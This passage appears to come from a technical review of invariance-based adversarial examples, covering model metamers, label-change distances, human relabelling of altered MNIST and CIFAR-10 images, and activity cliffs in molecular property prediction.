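L = −Σ yᵢ log F(x)ᵢ + Σ yᵢ log D(z_n)ᵢ.

Here yᵢ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and F(x)ᵢ and D(z_n)ᵢ are the probabilities that the scores and the nuisance classifier give to class i. The first sum is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is D's cross-entropy with the sign reversed, so it rises as D gets better at predicting the label. Training adjusts D to raise the second sum and the network to lower the total, so the network learns to prevent D from predicting the label. Because every step is invertible, the network cannot delete the label information and has to move it into the scores. Jacobsen and colleagues also add a term that pushes the ignored variables towards independent normal distributions,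 which makes training more stable.

They prove a guarantee for data that change after training. It assumes that the ignored variables contain no label information and gain none from the change. It also rules out label information that appears only when one combines the scores with the ignored variables. The scores then keep all the label information that the changed pictures still contain. (The theorem as printed promises as much information as before the change, but the proof does not establish this. It would be false if the change erased the digits altogether.)

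In practice, the MNIST network did not meet the first condition. A new classifier trained on its ignored variables had a test error of 27.7%. Guessing would give an error of 90%, so a good deal of label information remained, although Jacobsen and colleagues take the result as a sign that little was left. Still, gradually replacing one digit's ignored variables with another's changed only the digit's style. With ordinary cross-entropy, the same procedure turned it into the other digit. Classifying by the scores gave an error of 0.38%, practically the same as before.

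A harder test was shiftMNIST, a version of MNIST with an added clue to each digit. In one variant, the position of a single pixel indicates the digit. In the other, each digit has its own type of background texture. Jacobsen and colleagues created the shifted test images by removing the pixel or pairing the textures with digits at random.

| Planted clue | Network and loss | Error with the clue | Error without a reliable clue |
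|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | ResNet, cross-entropy | 0.00% | 73.80% |
| One pixel | Invertible, cross-entropy | 0.00% | 57.09% |
| One pixel | Invertible, independence cross-entropy | 0.02% | 34.73% |
| Texture | ResNet, cross-entropy | 0.00% | 87.83% |
| Texture | Invertible, cross-entropy | 0.18% | 73.71% |
| Texture | Invertible, independence cross-entropy | 0.53% | 59.99% |

The ResNet mislabelled nearly three-quarters of the digits when one pixel was removed, although a person could read them just as easily. With the same architecture, the new loss reduced the error rate by 22 percentage points in the pixel test and 14 in the texture test. The paper's headline gains of about 38 and 28 points are measured against the ResNet, so they include the effect of changing the architecture. The best network still mislabelled more than a third of the legible digits, and the method requires an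 invertible network.

### Asking people to recognise a network's equivalents

In metameric sampling, the researcher chooses a second picture to supply the content of the new one. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) removed this choice in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In research on human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as two mixtures of light that appear as the same colour. A model metamer is a picture that produces nearly the same activations as a natural picture at a chosen layer of a network.

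To make one, Feather and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels over 24,000 steps to minimise

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A is the list of activations for the natural picture and A′ the list for the noise. They accepted the result only if the activations matched far better than those of random pairs of training pictures, and if the network gave both pictures the same label. People recruited online then saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and picked one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

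The tests covered ten vision networks with ordinary training, five of them pretrained on larger datasets. People recognised metamers from the early layers well, but their accuracy fell with depth and was close to guessing at the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. Networks that learn without labels gave similar results, as did two speech-recognition networks. Training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make the metamers easier to recognise either.

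A noise picture that a network labels "dog" is a less serious failure than a picture of one animal that gets another animal's scores. People would give the noise the "garbage" label, so it doesn't meet Tramèr and colleagues' definition of an invariance-based adversarial example, which requires the picture to belong to another real class. But it shows that the network's last layers respond identically to pictures with and without anything people would recognise as a dog.

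Much of this invariance is specific to one network. Feather and colleagues found that other networks usually failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50, and that the metamers they did recognise were largely those that people recognised too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) switches between several networks every few steps while making a metamer, which produces more recognisable pictures. Late-layer metamers of single networks remained unrecognisable. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) makes metamers for networks whose inputs are sets of linked items instead of pictures.

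### Inner layers after adversarial training

Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made late-layer metamers easier for people to recognise in every vision network they tried, even though it demands more invariance. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Other networks also recognised these metamers better, which suggests that adversarial training had removed some of the invariances specific to each network. However, the metamers can lie far from the original picture, so these results are weak evidence about invariance errors within a fixed radius. Late-layer metamers also remained harder to recognise than natural pictures.

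More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Robustness and metamer recognisability were correlated across 26 vision networks (ρ = 0.73), but mainly because the adversarially trained networks did better on both than the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of the same small network that were about equally robust. The version that blurs its internal signals before shrinking them had much more recognisable metamers.

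In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for pictures that keep one class score close to that of a reference picture but differ from it as much as possible at a chosen layer. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the score fell by only 34% on average while the picture moved an ℓ2 distance of 271, further than the median distance between two ImageNet pictures. The opposite search, for a small change with a large effect, pushed the score below zero at a distance of 72. The network was therefore much more sensitive in some directions than in others, which a single radius cannot express.

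Tausani and colleagues then asked 25 people to classify pictures of this kind. The robust network's pictures were more recognisable than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, whichever layer the search used. The gap shrank with depth, because the robust network's pictures were most recognisable when the search maximised the difference in pixels and became less so when it used deeper layers, while the ordinary network showed the reverse. This pattern may depend on the norm, because with ℓ∞ adversarial training other robust networks recognised the deep-layer pictures at least as well as the pixel-level ones. The pictures also come from a generator trained on natural images, so they look more natural than metamers grown from noise, and the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

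### How much of picture space a class takes up

The set of pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class can also be measured. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, sampled it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network gave the class a probability above 90%. They then estimated the number of directions in which the samples vary, using

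(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance along one direction. The result is 3 if the variance is spread equally over three directions, and close to 1 if nearly all of it lies along one.

For an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, the set of images the network assigns to a class had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072. Real pictures of one class had about 10. For CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, the set of images matched to "a photo of a bedroom" had more than 135,000 dimensions out of 150,528, and the set for a string of random letters had about the same number. The images sampled from the networks' sets all looked like noise to people.

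Salvatore and colleagues argue that this also explains sensitivity errors. If the set of "cat" pictures extends in almost every direction, a photograph of a dog is bound to be close to one of them. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid goes from a few dimensions to all 3,072. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, fourteen times the usual ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10, so the simplified model alone does not explain attacks within that radius.

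Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets. The most robust network's sets still had a dimension of about 250, some 25 times the figure for real pictures. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, a few classes had much lower values, such as 80 for deer and 133 for dogs, and some of their samples looked like the animals. Some of the difference in dimension between networks may come from the 90% threshold, which is stricter for robust networks. They typically give only 60% to 70% probability to CIFAR-10 test pictures that they label correctly, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more.

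## Why a fixed radius fails when the label changes inside it

Metameric sampling and model metamers put no limit on how much a picture can change. Robust training considers only changes within a fixed radius, but it can introduce new invariance errors within that radius, because the training label may be wrong for some of the altered pictures. Tramèr and colleagues determine when this happens by comparing the radius with the distance at which the true label changes.

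### The smallest change that alters the label

For a picture x with true label y, they define the label-change distance as

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor garbage },

where O is the oracle and Δ a change to the picture. Changes that only make the picture unreadable do not count. The distance depends on the norm and on the picture. If someone can turn a particular 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, ε* for that 3 is at most 20 in ℓ0. Finding the exact value would mean asking people about every picture nearby, so researchers can usually give only an upper bound.

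A made-up task with two input numbers, a and b, shows how the radius and ε* interact. The true label is the sign of a, so b is irrelevant. The input (0.3, 0) has a positive label, and its label-change distance in ℓ∞ is 0.3.

With a radius of 0.2, a classifier that uses the sign of a + 0.4b is robust at this input, because the sum cannot fall below 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.02. But the radius is too small to include (0.3, −0.8), where the sum is −0.02 and the classifier changes its answer even though only b, the irrelevant number, has changed.

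With a radius of 0.4, a robust classifier has to call (−0.1, 0) positive because that point is 0.4 away from a positive input. Its true label is negative, so every classifier that meets the robustness requirement gets it wrong, however much data it learns from.

For an input x, let x₂ be the nearest input with a different true label, at distance ε*(x), and let x₁ be an input with the same label as x that is further from x than x₂ is. If the radius is smaller than ε*(x), x₁ is outside the ball and the classifier may mislabel it. If the radius is ε*(x) or more, x₂ is inside the ball, and a classifier that is robust and correct at x must mislabel x₂.

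No fixed radius can therefore force a classifier to behave like the oracle, because a small radius still permits errors and robustness at a large radius requires them. The oracle itself makes neither kind of error, and it is robust at x for any radius below ε*(x).

Using one radius for a whole dataset makes this worse. Suppose ε* is 0.2 for one digit and 0.45 for another. Requiring robustness at radius 0.3 forces an error near the first digit and leaves the second unprotected against harmless changes larger than 0.3.

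### Random noise and a pineapple

The argument holds only if a change that keeps an input's true label can be larger than one that alters it. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one, and misaligned otherwise.

In one example of misalignment, replacing the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. In another photograph, replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry takes a distance of 22. A classifier robust at these distances would have to ignore the new fruit, and one that responds to the fruit has no guarantee of robustness to the noise.

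The two changes have the same length because the ℓ2 norm adds up squared differences regardless of where they are. In a picture made of 150,528 values between 0 and 1, noise of length 19 changes each value by about 0.05. Changing every value in a 37-by-37-pixel patch by 0.3 gives about the same length, and the patch covers less than 3% of the picture. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the problem will arise in any dataset that contains small objects.

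However, a distance of 19 is much larger than the radii in common use. The largest change that RobustBench allows on ImageNet, 4/255 for every value, has an ℓ2 length of about 6. Tramèr and colleagues also cite an ℓ∞ change of 16/255, four times the usual radius, that makes a cat look like a shower-curtain print. Cats and shower curtains are both ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10, some defences aim for robustness at 32/255, also four times the usual radius, and changes of that size can blend one class into another. For photographs, these examples suggest a problem with larger radii more than a flaw in current models. Tramèr and colleagues think the conflict is not yet apparent there because nobody can train models robust enough to run into it.

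### What a perfect distance would require

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance fully aligned with the oracle, to use in place of an ℓp norm, is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

With such a distance for handwritten digits, ten labelled pictures, one of each digit, would be enough to label every new digit correctly. Each new digit would get the label of the nearest example. If the new digit is a 7, alignment guarantees that the example 7 is nearest, because it is the only one with the same label.

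Conversely, a perfect classifier gives us a distance that is aligned with the oracle. The distance between two pictures is 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not.

Alignment is a strict condition, though. In the task with two numbers, even a distance that ignores b is misaligned, because a = 0.3 is nearer to −0.1 than to 0.9. The proof rules out a perfect distance but not a better one, such as one under which slightly rotated copies of a picture are close together.

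Another option is to define adversarial examples using the oracle. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts a change as adversarial only if the true label stays the same and the classifier mislabels the altered input. Under this definition, a classifier that answers "5" when a 3 has become a 5 has not failed. But checking whether the true label has stayed the same requires the oracle.

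### Rounding every pixel

The MNIST classifier of Jacobsen and colleagues, which rounds every pixel to black or white before a network processes it, is an extreme case of robustness beyond the label-change distance. If a picture contains only pixels of exactly 0 and 1, no change of up to 0.45 survives the rounding, so on such pictures the classifier's robust accuracy at that radius equals its standard accuracy. (Real MNIST digits have some grey pixels at the edges of strokes, and these can flip.)

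Strokes that would turn a 1 into a 4 are also erased when drawn at a brightness of 0.45, although a person can see them. The later layers then receive the same input as they would for the original 1, so further training cannot help.

Rounding also made classifiers robust without reducing their accuracy on the tasks of Nakkiran and of Schmidt and colleagues. Those tasks rest on the assumption that small changes never alter the true label, but on MNIST a faint stroke can alter it.

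### Why test scores do not reveal the problem

Robust accuracy keeps the original label, so it counts "1" as the right answer for the 1 with faint strokes and can rank an overly invariant classifier above a correct one. Standard accuracy does not reveal the problem because the test set contains no such pictures. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large dataset of this kind might not contain their altered digits.

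A classifier that is robust beyond the label-change distance can score well only if the balls around training pictures of different classes rarely overlap. On MNIST, none overlap at a radius of 0.3, but some do at 0.4, because a picture halfway between the closest pair from different classes is within 0.37 of both. At 0.4, no classifier can be both correct and robust on every training picture, but the conflict may affect only a few of them.

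The robustness must also carry over to new pictures. Tramèr and colleagues cite a model certified to keep predicting the original label within a radius of 0.4 for at least 87% of MNIST test pictures. They infer that the dataset contains overly robust features, which predict its labels and survive changes large enough to alter the true label.

One such feature may be the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. They presume that this number is a poor guide to whether a handwritten digit in general is an 8, since people can write an 8 small or thin. In MNIST, however, it predicts the 8s fairly well. Changing pixels by 0.4 hardly affects the number, because a change of that size cannot move a black or white pixel across 0.5.

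### A task with one overly robust feature

To study such features exactly, Tramèr and colleagues adapted the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Each example has a hidden class z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 2 features:

x₁ = z/2,

x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise,

x₃, x₄, … (d of them) are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k.

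The true label is the sign of x₁, so no ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.5 can alter it. In the real world, k is large, say 100, and x₂ has the same sign as the label only 50.5% of the time. Dataset builders remove unusual inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues model this as lowering k to 1 + α. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the label with probability (1 + 1/1.1)/2, or 95.5%. Their general lower bound, 1 − α/2, gives 95%.

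Compare a classifier that uses only the sign of x₁ with one that uses only the sign of x₂:

| Feature used | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, radius 0.4 | Robust accuracy, radius 0.99 | Agreement with the oracle under the worst change, radius 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| x₂ | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0% |

An adversary with a budget of 0.99 can change an example with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1 to x₁ = −0.49 and x₂ = 0.01. The true label is now negative, but the classifier that uses x₂ still outputs "positive", which counts as correct under robust accuracy. In the other 4.5% of examples, x₂ has the wrong sign before any attack. So for every example, the classifier disagrees with the oracle under some permitted change.

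Minimising the robust risk therefore favours x₁ at any radius below 0.5 and x₂ at any radius from 0.5 up to 1. In the second range, adversarial training would reject a feature that always predicts the label correctly in favour of one that is barely better than chance outside the dataset. Randomising x₂ during training would remove its misleading correlation with the label, which is the idea behind the data augmentation that Tramèr and colleagues tried.

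They also claim that, when a few of the dataset's labels are wrong at random, the most accurate classifier is fragile because it gives some weight to the d weak features. But x₁ always determines the true label, and the other features carry no information about the random labelling mistakes, so the most accurate classifier needs only x₁ and is robust to any change below 0.5. The claim would hold only if x₁ were noisy or hard to learn, and they mention the second possibility in a footnote. The result for x₂ does not depend on this claim.

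### Separated classes and the pictures between them

Yang and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. For the MNIST training images, their theorem allows a radius of up to 0.37. Yet when Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 MNIST digits by at most 0.3, people gave 21 of them a new label.

Both results can be true because the altered digits are not in the dataset. Suppose a 4 consists of a particular 1 plus extra white strokes. Adding those strokes to the 1 at a brightness of 0.3 produces a picture that is 0.3 from the 1 and 0.7 from the 4. If people read this picture as a 4, ε* for the 1 is at most 0.3, even though every 4 in the dataset is more than twice that distance from the 1.

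The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof gives each input the class of the nearest class member, so it would label the faint 4 a 1. It is perfectly robust on the dataset partly because it makes invariance errors on inputs that lie between the classes. Yang and colleagues note that some dogs may look like cats, though clean datasets mostly leave such pictures out.

In a sample from the task of Tramèr and colleagues, noisy features keep examples with opposite labels far apart, as they do in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, but a change of just over 0.5 is enough to alter an example's true label.

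### Activity cliffs

A similar problem occurs in drug discovery, where a laboratory measurement takes the place of the oracle. Two molecules with nearly the same structure can have very different potency against the same biological target, even if they differ by only one atom. Chemists call such a pair an activity cliff. Models that predict potency from structure usually assume that similar molecules behave similarly, much as robust training assumes that nearby images share a label.

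van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, tested 24 machine-learning methods on molecules for 30 targets. They counted two molecules as similar if at least one of three measures put their similarity above 90%, and as a cliff if their potencies also differed at least tenfold. A software bug affected the split between training and test data, and van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2023) published new figures in *Correction to "Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs"*, with the same conclusions. In the corrected data, between 9% and 54% of the molecules for each target belonged to at least one cliff.

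All methods tended to do worse on these molecules, and neural networks that learned directly from molecular structure did worse than simpler methods that used hand-designed descriptions. Van Tilborg and colleagues measured errors in log units, where 1 means a factor of ten. For the best method, a support vector machine, the error on cliff molecules was on average 0.08 higher than on all molecules, but for one target the difference was 0.32. The largest difference for any method was 0.52, a factor of about 3.3. The average gap is small partly because the overall error includes the cliff molecules. Overall error was a fairly good guide to error on cliff molecules, since the two were highly correlated on most targets.

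Newer models have not closed the gap. In *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*, Surendran and Miranda-Quintana (2026) trained neural networks on the same 30 datasets. Their main network had an overall error of about 0.68 with an ordinary loss. They also tried losses that push molecules with different potencies apart in the network's internal representation, which is nearly the opposite of robust training. The best of these had an error of 0.76 on cliff molecules. The losses separated the representations but did not clearly improve the predictions. *Tabular foundation models for in-context prediction of molecular properties* (2026) reports that recent pretrained models mostly did worse on cliff molecules than on others.

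Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Molecular Similarity Works*, found errors at least 15% higher in the parts of a dataset with the steepest cliffs, and argue that averaging over all molecules hides this. Their evidence is weaker because their cliff pairs had an average similarity of only about 0.04 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The closest parallel to an invariance error comes from *Accurate prediction of activity cliff compounds based on bioactivity profiles* (Abe, Miyao and Bajorath, 2026). Abe and colleagues grouped molecules into series that share a core and differ in one attached part, then put all the active members of a series in the training data and all the inactive ones in the test data, or the reverse. Models that used molecular structure mostly did worse than chance, because the most similar training molecules had the opposite label. When the researchers instead kept each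 series entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, the median balanced accuracy was about 0.6, where chance is 0.5.

The scores fell below chance because this split is deliberately difficult, and the active and inactive labels come from screening tests that can be noisy. Still, the models gave nearly identical molecules the same answer when the true answers differed, even though nobody had trained them to be robust. Requiring the same answer for all molecules above some level of similarity would have forced such errors.

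Abe and colleagues also described each molecule by its results in 121 other laboratory tests instead of by its structure. On the difficult split, the median balanced accuracy was about 0.55, but it was 0.7 or more for some of the 50 tests they tried to predict. It was 0.82 for one enzyme test, where most of the useful information came from a single earlier test on a closely related enzyme. Copying each molecule's result from the most similar test worked almost as well as the trained models when a similar test existed, but failed otherwise.

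## Testing robust classifiers against human labels

Counting a network's invariance errors on images requires asking people what the altered images show. Tramèr and colleagues did this for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust at large perturbation radii, and many researchers considered adversarial robustness nearly solved there.

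### Turning one digit into another

Their automated attack doesn't use any network. It is designed only to change which digit a person sees, so the same altered images can test every classifier.

Suppose the starting picture is an 8. The attack searches the training set for the nearest digit of another class. A 3 that sits a little to the left would differ from the 8 in many pixels just because of its position, so the attack also tries versions of each training digit altered in ways that should not change its class. It rotates the digits by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels in a 28-by-28 image, shears them by up to 20% and resizes them by up to 50%.

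The ℓ0 attack marks every pixel where the 8 and the nearest 3 differ by more than 0.5 and groups these pixels into clusters. One cluster may open the left side of the 8, while another only thickens a stroke. The attack tries every combination of clusters, and a generative network trained on digits scores how plausible each result is. This step halves the number of changed pixels on average. The successful examples change about 26 of the 784 pixels.

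For ℓ∞, the attack moves every pixel towards the target digit by at most ε. Tramèr and colleagues restricted the target classes by hand, for instance turning a 1 only into a 7 or a 4, because this gave more convincing results.

One of the researchers also altered 50 randomly chosen test digits in an image editor that enforced the same limits.

### What people saw

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Raters agreed unanimously on the labels of 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of its raters agreed on a label other than the original.

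| Altered digits | Automated attack, share with a new label | Made by hand, share with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 55% | not reported |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The automated ℓ∞ attack is clearly weak. At a radius of 0.4, a person with an image editor changed the label more than twice as often, so the automated rates are only lower bounds on the share of digits whose label can be changed within that radius.

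For ℓ0, Tramèr and colleagues write that people chose a new label for 55 of the 100 digits, kept the old one for 34 and reached no consensus on 18, which adds up to 107. In an earlier paper, Jacobsen and colleagues gave 48, 34 and 18, which adds up to 100, although their table also had 55%. For ℓ∞ at 0.3, they gave 14 label changes in the text and 21% in the table. The higher figures probably count every digit whose most common answer was a new label, even if that label got less than 70% of the answers. Both papers used this looser rule to select digits for testing the networks, and the percentages in the ℓ0 results fit 55 digits but not 48. With the 70% threshold, the rates would be 48% for ℓ0 and 14% for ℓ∞.

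The samples are also small. With 100 digits, a rate of 21% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 30%. The raters gave about 2,000 labels to at least 350 altered digits, so each digit had five or six raters on average, and one careless answer could decide whether a digit passed the 70% rule.

### Which labels the networks gave

Tramèr and colleagues then tested six networks on the digits that people had relabelled and counted how often each network gave the new label. All six had matched human labels on 99% of unaltered digits.

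The ordinary network was a ResNet-18. The sparse defence uses a Fourier transform to undo changes to a few pixels. ABS (analysis by synthesis) has a generative model of each digit and picks the digit whose model best explains the picture. Binary-ABS does the same after rounding the pixels to black or white. The last two are adversarially trained networks from Mądry and colleagues. The table also gives each network's robust accuracy.

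| Network | Robust accuracy, ℓ0 of 25 | Agreement with people, ℓ0 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement with people, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.4 | Agreement with people, ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Sparse | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19%† | 0% | 27%† |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 0% | 56%† | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16%† |
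| Adversarial, ℓ2 2 | 40% | 27%† | 1% | 5%† | 0% | 19%† |

A dagger marks changes larger than the defence was built to withstand. For example, turning 25 pixels from black to white is an ℓ2 change of length 5, well above the radius of 2 used to train the last network. Tramèr and colleagues warn against counting these entries as successful attacks, because nobody had claimed robustness to changes that large.

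Every defended network agreed with human labels less often than the undefended network did, at every setting. The contrast between robust accuracy and agreement with human labels was sharpest for Binary-ABS at ℓ∞ 0.4. Its robust accuracy of 60% was by far the best of the six networks, but when a change of that size had turned one digit into another, it gave the new label only 8% of the time.

However, greater robustness did not always mean lower agreement with human labels. Binary-ABS was the network most robust to ℓ0 changes, yet it matched human labels more often than the sparse defence did. The network trained for ℓ∞ robustness had no ℓ0 robustness, yet it matched human labels 24 percentage points less often than the ordinary network.

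The results at ℓ∞ 0.3 come from only 21 digits, so the ordinary network's 33% is seven correct answers. Agreement with the human labels was higher at 0.4, at 51% of 37 digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a larger change to a digit is more likely to change a network's answer, so the relabelled digits at 0.3 are harder.

The comparison also depends heavily on the choice of ordinary network. The one Jacobsen and colleagues tested in 2019 agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ0 digits and none of the ℓ∞ digits. ABS and the ℓ∞-trained network did no worse than that network on ℓ0, and no defence could have done worse than it at ℓ∞ 0.3. The 2020 comparison therefore shows that some ordinary networks handle these digits much better than the defended ones, but not that ordinary training reliably produces such a network.

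### Training at larger radii

In a cleaner comparison, Tramèr and colleagues varied only the training radius. They trained networks of one architecture with ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.4 and tested them on the relabelled ℓ∞ digits. Agreement with the human labels fell as the radius grew. They found the same pattern for ℓ0 using networks trained with ℓ1 radii up to 15. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so bounding it also limits how many pixels can change completely.

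The standard robustness tests show nothing wrong with the same networks:

| Training radius | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

The network trained at 0.4 looks best here, but it was the one that agreed with people least.

Agreement fell below the ordinary network's level even at radii of 0.1 and less. This is surprising, because a network trained at 0.1 never has to keep its answer for a digit altered by 0.3. The argument that a training radius beyond the label-change distance forces errors therefore can't explain the result. The network seems to have learned to ignore some kinds of change even when they are larger than those it was trained on.

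Its robustness did not extend in the same way. A network trained at 0.2 classified only 6% of digits correctly under attack at 0.3, although it made more invariance errors at that distance than the ordinary network. Both results are possible because PGD searches for the worst change to each digit, so one weak direction is enough to cause a failure. An invariance error requires only one change that alters the label people give but not the network's prediction. A network can keep the same prediction under most changes of size 0.3 and still be easily fooled in a few directions.

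Tramèr and colleagues contrast this with a finding by Engstrom and colleagues that, for a robust network, it is hard to find two pictures that people label differently but that get nearly the same class scores. Adversarial training can therefore make the scores more informative while making the final label too stable under small changes.

### A certificate for the wrong label

Certified networks show most clearly what local robustness guarantees. Tramèr and colleagues tested an MNIST network by Zhang and colleagues (2019), which has a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. This time they used all of the altered digits, including those that people had not relabelled.

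| Altered digits, ℓ∞ 0.4 | Digits that people relabelled | Network gave the original test label | Network agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 automated | 37% | 96% | 63% |
| 50 made by hand | 88% | not reported | 12% |

(The introduction to the paper gives 60% instead of 63%.)

The proof is correct about how often the network keeps the original test label, and the 96% result is consistent with it. But the proof does not show that this label is right for every altered picture, and people judged it wrong for 44 of the 50 handmade digits.

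Both agreement figures equal the share of digits that people did not relabel (100 − 37 = 63 and 100 − 88 = 12), so a program that always repeated the original test label would get the same scores. Tramèr and colleagues correctly describe 12% as no better than chance, but the network gets that score by giving the old answer as reliably as its certificate guaranteed, not by guessing.

Someone who gave the 50 handmade digits the same labels as the raters would have a robust accuracy of at most 12% on them, so high robust accuracy at a radius of 0.4 is evidence against a classifier.

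### Training on the altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues published their code and altered digits. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues used both in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) to test a small MNIST network before and after adversarial training at ℓ∞ 0.3. They also tried to repair the network by adding 500 altered digits to its training data.

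The algorithm's own labels were unreliable, as expected, since the attack often fails to change what people see. Rauter and colleagues therefore asked ten people to label the 500 digits and used the most common answer for each.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement with people on handmade digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
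| Adversarial, then altered digits with algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with people's labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together, with people's labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adversarial training lowered agreement with human labels by 22 points, which supports the earlier result using a different ordinarily trained network. Retraining on altered digits afterwards removed much of the robustness. Training on adversarial examples and altered digits together gave a compromise, with less robustness than adversarial training alone and less agreement than ordinary training.

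These numbers are rough. Results swung widely during training, and at one point the jointly trained network had 87% robust accuracy and 76% agreement. Choosing that point after seeing the results would overstate how well the method works. The standard accuracy of 99.9% is also suspiciously high for such a small network. Rauter and colleagues trained on all 60,000 training digits but decided when to stop using a validation set, which may have come from the test digits. They tested only on MNIST and suggest repeating the work on other datasets.

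### Attacked photographs on CIFAR-10

Radii for photographs are much smaller. It is not obvious that a change of 8/255, about a tenth of the MNIST radius of 0.3, could ever alter the true label.

Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so AutoAttack fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team labelled these altered pictures and marked each answer as low or high confidence, then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, also labelled the altered pictures.

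The three people gave the original label to about 64% of the altered pictures on average, and GPT-4 to 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would be right on the other 7,371 pictures. Under that assumption,

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.5%

is the average human accuracy on attacked pictures.

Some of the missing 9.5 points come from pictures that were hard to read even before the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues report that people did 25% worse on the altered pictures than on the originals. If that means percentage points, people labelled about 89% of the originals correctly, and the hard ones account for roughly 3 of the 9.5 points.

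The team also judged each altered picture separately, counting it as valid if one labeller recognised its original class with high confidence or if at least two of the four labellers gave the right answer. This left 727 invalid pictures, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers made the same wrong choice. The team calls these deceptive and the rest ambiguous. In the deceptive pictures, the attack had added features of a bird, deer or dog that the original lacked.

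For roughly 280 test pictures, or just under 3%, at least two of three people saw another class in a version within 8/255 of the original, so the label-change distance of these pictures seems to be smaller than the standard radius. Removing all 727 invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%.

Attacks can also make images ambiguous during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that looks like either a horse or a dog after the weaker ten-step attack used in adversarial training. They don't report how many such pictures there are.

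The study is limited because all three human raters belonged to the team and knew that an attack had altered the pictures. The validity rule is also a judgement call, though a stricter rule would classify more pictures as invalid.

### Does the scaling law agree with people?

Bartoldson and colleagues think the human estimate explains why their scaling law levels off near 90%. The match is less exact than it looks. The law predicts a loss, and they convert it to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their trained networks:

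accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

With perfect generated pictures and unlimited computation, the main formula predicts a remaining loss of 0.48, which gives 89.8% accuracy. A second formula, which better describes how networks overfit to poor generated pictures, predicts a loss of 0.52 and an accuracy of 86.8%. For one of the best sets of generated pictures actually available, the main formula predicts a loss of 0.56 and an accuracy of 83.8%. All of these accuracies are well above those of the networks used to fit the line.

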